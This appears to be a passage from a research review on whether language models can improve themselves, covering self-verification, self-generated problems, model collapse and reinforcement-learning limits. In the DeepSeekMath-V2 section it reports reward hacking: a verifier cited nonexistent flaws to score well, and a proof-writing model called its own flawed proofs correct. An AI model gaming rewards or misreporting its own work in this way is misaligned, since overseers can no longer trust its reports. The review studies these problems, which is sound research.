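If nobody has an answer key, the model could perhaps check its own work. Whether that helps depends on the generation-verification gap, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined in *Mind the Gap*. Let f(y | x) be the probability that a model f writes answer y to problem x, and let J(f) be its average score. A verifying model g gives each answer a weight w(x, y), which in the simplest case is 1 for answers it keeps and 0 for the rest. Applying these weights produces a new distribution,

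f_g(y | x) = f(y | x) w(x, y) / Σ f(y′ | x) w(x, y′),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. The gap is the improvement in the average score:

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model's judgement can improve its output. For example, a model might get a problem right 40% of the time and, when checking its answers, keep 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It then keeps half of its answers, and 64% of those are right, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If it kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

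Song and colleagues measured the gap before any retraining, because a retrained model may score higher just by learning the required answer format. They sampled 128 answers per problem from models of many sizes. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had no gap, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the gap, measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew with pre-training compute, at least for some ways of asking the model to judge answers.

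The theory that checking is easier than solving was a poor guide to where the gap is large. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, yet on small four-by-four puzzles only the largest models gained from judging their own answers. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model's accuracy rose from 9% to 26%. Smaller models apparently couldn't do even this easy check reliably. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model. Song and colleagues suggest that a model has either learned a fact or hasn't, so checking its own answer doesn't help.

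Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show that this is only partly true, because a gap does exist for half-learned facts. They invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, trained eight open models on them, and tested at each stage whether a model could name the cure and whether it could confirm or reject a suggested one. The models consistently learned to verify an answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed once the model had seen the fact often enough, but it reopened when training moved to unrelated material, because the models forgot how to produce the answer sooner than how to recognise it.

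That doesn't make the models good judges of their own answers, though. In the main tests, someone else supplied the candidate answer, but self-improvement requires a model to spot its own errors. The models also kept confirming an old fact after they had learned its replacement, which would be a serious fault in a verifier.

Other work suggests that solving problems and checking answers are separable but related abilities. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that one kind of verifier built from a language model can recognise correct answers that the model would almost never write. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving mathematics problems as models trained to solve them, and used shorter reasoning.

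Perhaps the most important of Song and colleagues' results for recursive self-improvement comes from pairing different models. Pairing the same generator with a stronger verifier widened the gap, while pairing the same verifier with a stronger generator narrowed it, because the stronger generator's mistakes were harder to detect. If a loop improves only the model that writes answers, its verifier will gradually become less able to detect that model's mistakes.

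### How far self-checking gets without an answer key

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (June 2026), Qi, Baby and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared self-checking with checking against an answer key. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. The model received puzzles without solutions, wrote several answers to each and judged every answer several times. It was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The comparison runs used the answer key to judge the answers instead.

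The table shows the results for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. The easy puzzles had two or three people, the harder ones had four or five, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

| Judge of the easy puzzles | Judge of the harder puzzles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 31.0% |
| The model | Not used | 40.7% |
| Answer key | Not used | 46.6% |
| The model | The model | 44.8% |
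| Answer key | The model | 48.0% |
| The model | Answer key | 53.3% |
| Answer key | Answer key | 53.3% |

When the model judged its own answers, it achieved more than half of the available gain. On the easy puzzles, its judgements could replace the answer key without lowering final performance, as long as the key was available for the harder ones. The key mattered most near the limit of the model's ability, where a self-improving model would not have one. These figures also somewhat overstate the model's performance, because they use the best of several thresholds for accepting an answer.

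Size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%. The 12-billion-parameter model rose from 47.5% to 52.8% when it could also criticise and revise its answers. With the answer key, it reached 53.6%. Qi and colleagues regard this as nearly closing the gap, but the answer-key run seems to have used the simpler method without revision, so combining the key with revision might have raised the score further. It is not known whether much larger models would close the gap completely.

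The gains were also smaller outside the puzzles. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 general reasoning questions, many with no checkable answer, its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model failed to distinguish plausible reasoning from correct reasoning, although they could not rule out that the questions were less suited to the tests.

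### Training a better verifier

One way to improve a weak verifier is to train it, as Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek did for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score, with a higher reward for closer predictions.

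With this reward, the verifier could earn full marks for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaws it cited didn't exist. Shao and colleagues asked experts to grade the verifier's criticisms and used those grades to train a second model, a "meta-verifier", that checks whether the alleged flaws are real. They then made its grade part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

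This is a measured case of reward hacking during training, or at least of an opportunity for it. The accuracy of the scores alone would not have revealed the problem. However, the meta-verifier was also used to measure the improvement, so part of that improvement may reflect the verifier learning to produce what the meta-verifier scores highly.

The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked that model to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based about a quarter of its reward on how accurately it assessed itself, so that admitting an error earned more reward than hiding it. As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. These data came from checking each proof many times and using the meta-verifier to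 confirm the flaws. In the last two rounds this process replaced human scoring entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score that year was 90. For each problem, it wrote and revised many proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it reached the limit on rounds, and mathematicians then graded the selected proofs. So a model can learn to verify work that no simple program can check, but this one's training started from expert judgements of both proofs and criticisms.

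Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, do not use expert marking. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution can often find it when it also sees a correct solution. They have the model generate criticisms with the correct solution in view, then train it to produce similar criticisms without seeing that solution.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that it solved less than a fifth of the time. The model wrote a solution, the verifier criticised it, and the model revised it, for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained verifier, accuracy soon stalled while the verifier's scores kept rising, a pattern similar to reward hacking. Accuracy reached 27.4% with the trained verifier, compared with 20.6% with the untrained one and 17.8% for a model four times larger without a verifier. On science questions that the model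 had never solved in initial testing, accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21%.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solution-writing model inside this loop. Its first-attempt accuracy also rose, from 36.7% to 47.7%, although further ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. Most of the benefit apparently came from practice at using criticism rather than from a better verifier. On a combined set of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the model criticised itself. In both versions, known final answers still determined the reward, so neither shows a model improving without outside checks.

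### Models that set their own problems

Training needs a supply of new problems, even when answers can be checked perfectly. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model play two roles, a proposer that invents problems and a solver that answers them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs each proposed program to get the true answer, discards programs that crash or give different results when run twice, and later checks the solver's answer.

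The proposer earns its reward for difficulty. If r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the reward is

0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise.

The proposer gets no reward for problems that the solver always or never gets right. Among the rest, harder problems bring a higher reward, so with eight attempts the reward is highest for a problem that the solver gets right exactly once. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and less for a wrong one. Both roles share weights, so an improvement in the solver immediately changes which problems are rewarded.

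This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen programming model from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though the model had practised only on programs. Averaged over both subjects, it scored 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Several models trained on human-selected mathematics problems still did better in mathematics. Larger models gained more, with total improvements of 5.7 points for 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion.

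The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage. The base model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and the interpreter supplied correct answers throughout. Qi and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter models on Knights and Knaves. The models scored 5.1% and 8.5%, while Qwen's ordinary chat version scored 18.1%. The comparison isn't controlled, because the chat version had received other training, but it suggests that the new reasoning skills were not very general.

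Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the interpreter as well. They start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that sets problems and a Solver that answers them. The two train in turn, each frozen while the other learns (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026). The true answers are unknown, so the Solver answers each question many times and its most common answer is treated as correct (a "pseudo-label"). The Challenger gets the most reward for questions on which about half of the Solver's answers agree, and loses reward for repeating itself. Huang and colleagues report gains of 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

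Agreement among the Solver's answers is a risky substitute for checking that they are correct. The answers may split because a question is hard or because it is badly written, and the Challenger earns the same reward either way. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning What to Practice* that questions can grow longer without targeting any new weakness, as in their example of a problem that gained extra story text but no extra mathematics. The most common answer is also wrong more often as the questions get harder.

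*AERO* (2026) reports an experiment in which the share of correct pseudo-labels fell to 35% by the fifth and last round, so most of the labels would have taught the Solver wrong answers. The model's errors are systematic because its votes favor the mistakes it already tends to make. Correctness was judged against DeepSeek-R1's answers, however, so some of the apparent errors may be R1's own.

Pseudo-labels don't always get worse. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), their accuracy rose steadily over three rounds. The problems came from an unlabelled collection, not from a Challenger rewarded for making the Solver disagree with itself, and the model gradually shifted towards harder ones as it improved.

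Several later methods use some outside help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, which shows the Challenger a few human-written examples. Wei and colleagues' method, DiagEvo, uses a separate model to work out why the Solver failed and aims new questions at those causes. It also drops questions on which the two most common answers are nearly tied. The table gives the average scores that Wei and colleagues report on five mathematics tests.

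| Method | Outside help during training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 53.0% | 63.4% |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 59.8% | 66.4% |
| R-Zero | None | 60.6% | 67.8% |
| R-Few | Some human-written examples | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| DiagEvo | A separate, fully trained model | 68.3% | 72.3% |

The figures for Absolute Zero and R-Few come from another team's runs, so small differences mean little. Absolute Zero also trained only on programs, which puts it at a disadvantage in a comparison on mathematics. Still, the two methods that add human examples or another model to the R-Zero design do clearly better than R-Zero. DiagEvo's diagnosing model had already had far more training than the Solver, and some of the gain may come from that training.

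### Does the loop spread beyond checkable subjects?

Absolute Zero made models better at mathematics by training them on programs, and R-Zero made models better at both mathematics and general reasoning. But the tests of general reasoning also have known answers, so these results only show that skills can transfer between subjects where answers can be checked. When answers can't be checked, models are harder to train and their progress is much harder to measure.

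Researchers can sometimes make a subject checkable. In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), models write small simulators of cause and effect, for example of how a drug acts on a tumour. A program can then calculate what would have happened under a different treatment, which nobody can observe in a real patient, and the answers become training data. Practice on these simulators improved the models' causal reasoning, including on medical material they had not trained on. The method checks whether an answer follows from the simulator, but someone still has to check whether the simulator fits the world. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts to turn a standard stroke-assessment scale into a simulator step by step.

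An Epoch AI essay from early 2025 predicted that AI would progress faster on work that can be easily checked than on other work. Its author saw a roughly 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI would be better than any human mathematician at proving or disproving arbitrary statements within 30 days. The author expected most economically valuable work, such as video editing, to lag behind because judging it requires slow or expensive feedback. AI research was also expected to resist full automation for several years because so much of it depends on experiments.

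The mathematical half of the forecast now looks cautious. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours and that a computer checked the proof. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples, which are often easier to check than long proofs, made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems. Testing the forecast exactly would require a direct contest between AI and mathematicians on arbitrary statements, but few people would now expect the mathematicians to win.

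These results show what the models can do, but not which training method produced the ability. Training on checked solutions probably contributed, but better base models and more computing power may have contributed too. In the case of Navier–Stokes, having thousands of agents search at once may also have helped. The results also don't show that the models invented their own practice problems.

The other half of the forecast is harder to judge. Models have become very good at programming, where results can largely be checked, but Anthropic's June 2026 account still put people well ahead at choosing research goals. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested a related skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people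 and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, which also reports that two other new models scored close to chance.

With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points in either direction, so a score slightly below chance probably means no skill rather than consistently bad judgement. Disagreements among the experts also limit how high any score could go. Even so, newer models did no better than older ones on this test, in a year when AI was solving famous problems in mathematics. If models can't tell a good research proposal from a bad one, a loop that relies on their judgement has little basis for choosing what AI research to try next.

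### The dispute over the supply of tasks

For work that no program can check, someone has to build the practice tasks, usually as simulated environments in which a model can act and receive a score. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement about how quickly these environments can be built. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds them for several leading AI companies, and he says human expertise is the main constraint. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, for example, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply of top specialists is limited. He warns that companies will "just produce slop" if they try to go too fast.

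Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, thinks this will slow an intelligence explosion even if AI systems take over the research. Building better AI involves many skills that people learn through experience, from research taste to running huge computing clusters and making the chips inside them. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, gathering enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such delays to add up to several years.

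Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, doesn't expect the bottleneck to last. People learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI needs, and a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so much more efficient learning must be possible. Davidson thinks automated researchers would probably find such a method quickly. A system that had learned to pick up law, games and drug discovery from simulated practice might then need only a few human-made tasks to learn a new field. Davidson also told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." AI companies have a strong financial incentive, since they already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

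The disagreement is over whether more efficient learning would help when the relevant data doesn't exist. Reed says it would not, and he also doubts that automated researchers will be especially good at finding new paradigms. Davidson's comparison with people shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers will discover it soon, and people also rely on teachers and years of experience. McIntyre knows the current work first-hand, though his company benefits if good environments are scarce. For current methods, the evidence favours Reed and McIntyre. Models can already write their own practice problems when a program can check the answers, but programs mostly can't do this for chip manufacturing, research taste or attacks on AI systems.

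## How far repeated training rounds go

Even with good checks and plenty of problems, a self-training loop may stop improving the model. Most experiments are too short to show whether it does. Singh and colleagues ran at most three rounds and Costello and colleagues at most four, but the argument for recursive self-improvement depends on what happens over many more.

### Model collapse

Suppose a model can solve a problem in ten equally good ways and uses each 10% of the time. It generates ten attempts, and the next model learns to use each method as often as it appears in them. By chance, some methods appear several times and others not at all, so on average only about six and a half of the ten remain after the first round. A method that drops out has zero probability, so it can't return. If the process repeats for long enough, only one method remains, even though all ten were equally good.

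A simple measure of variety is the chance that two attempts use different methods. With M attempts per round, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/M each round. The table shows this chance for M = 10, next to a version in which each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of coming from the original model.

| Round | All attempts from the latest model | One in ten from the original model |
|---|---|---|
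| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 53% | 64% |
| 10 | 31% | 58% |
| 20 | 11% | 57% |

With 1,000 attempts per round, variety would shrink by only 0.1% each round, but a method that the model uses once in a thousand attempts would still have a 37% chance of disappearing in a single round.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called this process model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Over successive generations, the output drifted towards text to which the first model assigned high probability, but it also included some errors that the first model would never have made. Performance on real text got worse. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round,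 the damage was minor, although those runs also trained for twice as long. The models generated text with beam search, which favours the most probable text and so probably reduced variety faster than ordinary sampling would have.

Later theory confirms that keeping the old data matters a great deal. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves for simple linear models that the error grows without limit if each round's data replace the last, but stays below a fixed bound if the data accumulate. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that mixing in real data doesn't help unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. These results seem opposed but can both hold, because the first paper defines collapse as an error that grows forever and the second as any lasting loss compared with real data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse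 in 28 papers. They argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly come from experiments that delete all earlier data, which AI companies have no reason to do, but they take the loss of rare material seriously.

A data flywheel also differs from these experiments in that it selects which outputs to keep. In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, Branwen points out that choosing one output from 1,024 can add up to 10 bits of information that a random output lacks. Selected outputs can also carry the results of computation. If a model finds a solution after hours of searching, its successor can train on that solution and learn to find similar ones quickly, even if every fact in it was already in the training data.

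In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested selection over 40 rounds by retraining an image model on its own images, starting from one trained on only 500 handwritten digits. The digits degenerated without a filter, but with one they ended up looking about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. The improvement came from the filter, which contained more information about digits than the model did. Yi and colleagues also prove, again for linear models, that such a loop converges on the estimate built into the verifier. A stricter filter changes how fast the loop converges but not where it ends up, so if the verifier is biased, early gains can level off or reverse.

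Experiments with language models in 2026 mostly fit this picture. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two models on their own text for ten generations in English, German and Turkish. Without a filter, the language first became more systematic in how it built meanings out of parts, then less so. Filtering by task success sustained the improvement, but discarding text at random did not. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026), another model's use of question marks fell by 92% over eleven generations, while its use of discourse markers more than doubled.

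The most worrying result for self-improvement comes from *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), in which four code models repeatedly trained on their own programs. Filters kept programs that compiled, were predictable, scored well for quality, or had the model's own approval. No filter prevented collapse in every model family, and by the fifth round all four models scored close to zero on LiveCodeBench, a test with harder problems. But none of these filters reliably checks whether a program does what the problem asks, which good unit tests would do.

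### Loops that rise and then fall

Even a loop that checks for correct answers can damage the model. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming, using an automatic grader that rewarded only correct code. The solve rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 updates, then fell to almost zero by the 200th, though the tasks hadn't changed. Lin's explanation is that the early updates sharpened useful habits, while later ones narrowed the model to brittle patterns and overwrote its general knowledge of how to write code.

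That was a single run, so Lin also chained ten shorter runs of 20 updates and repeated the chains. Simple reinforcement learning ended at an average of 11.8%. The group-based algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1 reached 20.7%, and simple reinforcement learning with early stopping reached 22.2%. Combining the group-based algorithm with early stopping reached 17.0%. It should have worked best, but one of its three chains collapsed in the last run and pulled the average down. With either algorithm, a typical run ended about 17 points below its own peak.

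Lin's experiments show that an exact check isn't enough to keep training stable, but other long runs have avoided this kind of collapse. R1-Zero improved over 10,400 updates. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 updates without a comparable fall.

In R-Zero, a model sets its own problems and treats its most common answer to each as correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this method for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. They tested each version of the model on the same 500 problems, with eight attempts at each.

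| Round | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Distinct correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Their explanation is that later updates add no "learnable information". To estimate this quantity, they train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict:

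C = (average difficulty of the new round) − (average difficulty of the previous round).

If C is close to zero, the new round mostly repeats the contents of the last one. C reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues saw the same rise, plateau and decline in accuracy in all six methods they tracked. C dropped below their alarm level one to four rounds before each peak. Stopping training once C had stayed low for two rounds raised the average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, almost as high as picking the best round in hindsight. Adding outside problems at that point raised their own method's mathematics average by another 2.1 points.

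C is useful as a warning sign, but it measures the novelty of the data rather than its value. A round of nonsense would be hard to predict, so it would score as highly informative. Making the data more unusual therefore isn't enough to keep a training loop improving.

Changing the mix of training problems can postpone the decline. In *Better, Faster* (2026), a small model trained on medical questions got better and then worse over five rounds with either STaR or ReST-EM, perhaps because easy questions dominated the training data. When the researchers shifted the balance towards harder questions, the model improved in every round, though by less each time.

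*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that repeated training rounds can keep improving a model. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote its own programming tasks, and an interpreter supplied the correct answers. The models from three separate runs were then tested on 889 questions, none of which the original model had answered correctly. Together they answered 103 correctly after one generation, 172 after two and 209 after three. The models kept improving, but the net gains shrank from 103 to 69 to 37. Most of the larger apparent gains in an earlier version of the experiment came from the model adapting to the way the researchers asked the questions.

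A rising score also doesn't mean the model is getting better at improving itself. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a model writes edits to its own weights, and an outer program selects the best results. Eight extra rounds raised one version's score on GSM8K from 28.7% to 62.2%, but the model became no better at writing the edits. The score rose because more rounds gave the outer program more chances to find a good edit.

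### The base-model ceiling

A model trained on its own correct solutions cannot learn from solutions it never produces. Reinforcement learning may therefore make a model faster at finding solutions it could already produce, without enabling it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. For a problem with solve rate s,

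pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k,

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows how many problems the model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented test of two problems.

| | Solve rate, problem A | Solve rate, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
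| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

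Lucky guessing probably doesn't explain most of the problems that a weak base model solves when given hundreds of attempts, though it may explain some. Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test. In contrast, models trained on a stronger model's solutions did learn to solve problems that the base model could not.

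Later evidence partly supports them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model could solve all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. However, when one training run continued for 2,000 updates after it seemed to have levelled off, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with formatting errors ignored.

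The main counterexample from 2025 is ProRL, a much longer reinforcement learning run by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), it extended what the model could solve on tasks where the base model was weak, particularly puzzles with letters on a grid. The paper also reports a clearer case, in which a 4-billion-parameter model failed every problem in a family of programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, but solved them all after training in stages. Rewarding only complete solutions would have taught it nothing at first, so the early stages presumably provided some easier signal.

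A little outside help can have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a group of attempts that all fail has no effect on the weights. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, pick ten problems that a model typically needs just over 32 attempts to solve and ten just beyond what it can solve in 256. They train the model on a teacher's solutions to all 20, then return to ordinary reinforcement learning. After up to three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning alone had lowered it by 0.5. This is weak evidence for self-improvement because the solutions come from a teacher, but it suggests that a model may need very few new ideas to start improving again.

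*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes in a single model. Training on mathematics lowered its pass@1,024 on the AIME, where the base model could already solve many problems. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

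These results suggest that the range of problems a model can solve tends to grow on tasks where the base model succeeds only rarely, or where staged rewards or a teacher provide the first successes. It tends to shrink where the base model already solves most problems given enough attempts, because the model has little left to gain and can lose methods it rarely uses. Longer and more varied training probably helps, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say how much.

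A higher pass@k also doesn't prove that the model has learned a new method. Raising a solve rate from 0.01% to 1% raises pass@256 from about 3% to 92%, even though the model could already produce the solution. Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting a fixed set of strategies can produce either kind of change.

This distinction may matter less for a self-improvement loop, though, because the loop can train only on solutions it finds. R1-Zero made just 16 attempts at each question. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, it has a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts but only a 1.6% chance in 16. If practice on related problems raises its solve rate to 5%, the chance of a success in 16 attempts rises to 56%. Yue and colleagues' measure would count the problem as within reach from the start, but the loop is unlikely to learn from it until the solve rate rises. Loops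 without an answer key may need a much higher starting accuracy. Qi and colleagues estimate that their self-checking method needed about 30% accuracy on the test puzzles before it did more good than harm, though they infer this from only a few model sizes.

### How rewarding success narrows the attempts

Reinforcement learning can reduce variety even when every reward is correct. Take a model that solves a problem by one method in 4% of attempts and by another in 1%. In a simplified model, each method i has a score θᵢ, and its probability pᵢ is proportional to e^θᵢ. Reinforcement learning changes each score at the rate

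pᵢ(rᵢ − s),

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct method and 0 for failure, and s is the overall solve rate. Both correct methods gain, but the more common one gains faster because the rate includes its probability. Following the equation until the model solves the problem 99% of the time gives these values.

| Solve rate | Common method | Rare method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 4 to 1 |
| 50% | 46.6% | 3.4% | 14 to 1 |
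| 99% | 98.2% | 0.8% | 127 to 1 |

The rare method ends up less likely than it was before training, even though it always earned the full reward. Training on a filtered set of solutions would, on average, have kept the ratio at 4 to 1. Cheng and colleagues show that a small penalty for moving away from the original model can also preserve this ratio in theory, although one didn't prevent the collapse in Lin's experiments.

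The same narrowing occurs in real models. Cheng and colleagues sorted 16 solutions to each of 240 questions by their main idea. For equal numbers of solutions, the average number of ideas per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming question, the base model used three approaches, while all 16 solutions from the trained model used the same one. But about 13% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at that question, although the base model might have used it if given more attempts.

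The model learns less in later rounds as its solutions become less varied. On more problems, its attempts all fail because it has abandoned the method it needs, or they all succeed, and it learns nothing in either case. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the number of distinct correct methods per problem fell by almost half between rounds 4 and 15. Restarting from the original model each round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, recovers some of the lost variety but discards anything later models learned that isn't in the data.

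### What more reinforcement learning costs

A loop can also stop because the next gain takes too much compute. In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated how much is needed from charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. Increasing o1's thinking time a hundredfold raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Increasing its reinforcement learning a hundredfold raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The chart for o3 fits this estimate: its score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

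Ord also argues that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from longer answers. Training somewhat improved answers of a given length, but it helped more by letting the model make good use of a much longer chain of thought, about 30 times longer in one example. A company pays for training once, but it pays for the longer answers every time someone uses the model.

Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training at first, because it was such a small part of it. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning run used only 3.75% as much computing power as its pre-training. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 model had used about as much for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord guesses that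 a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase, which nobody could afford.

The millionfold figure combines several rough conversions, and the slopes come from a few charts by one company, some with the numbers removed from the compute axis. The slopes also apply to particular training recipes rather than to reinforcement learning in general. Longer answers are less of an obstacle for a self-improving model than for a company's budget, since distillation can teach the next model to reach the same answers with shorter reasoning.

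Khatri and colleagues measured the cost directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the solve rate R on unseen problems to an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the computing power spent, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the point at which half of the gain has arrived, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has half of its total gain at C_mid, 67% at twice that compute, 80% at four times and 89% at eight times. Their recipe, ScaleRL, followed its curve closely. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run predicted the result at 100,000.

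For a fixed model and fixed training data, progress levels off, but the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Most of the popular adjustments changed only how fast the model approached that ceiling. A few changed the ceiling, including a fix for small numerical errors in the model's last layer, which raised it from 52% to 61%. Changing the model helped even more. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

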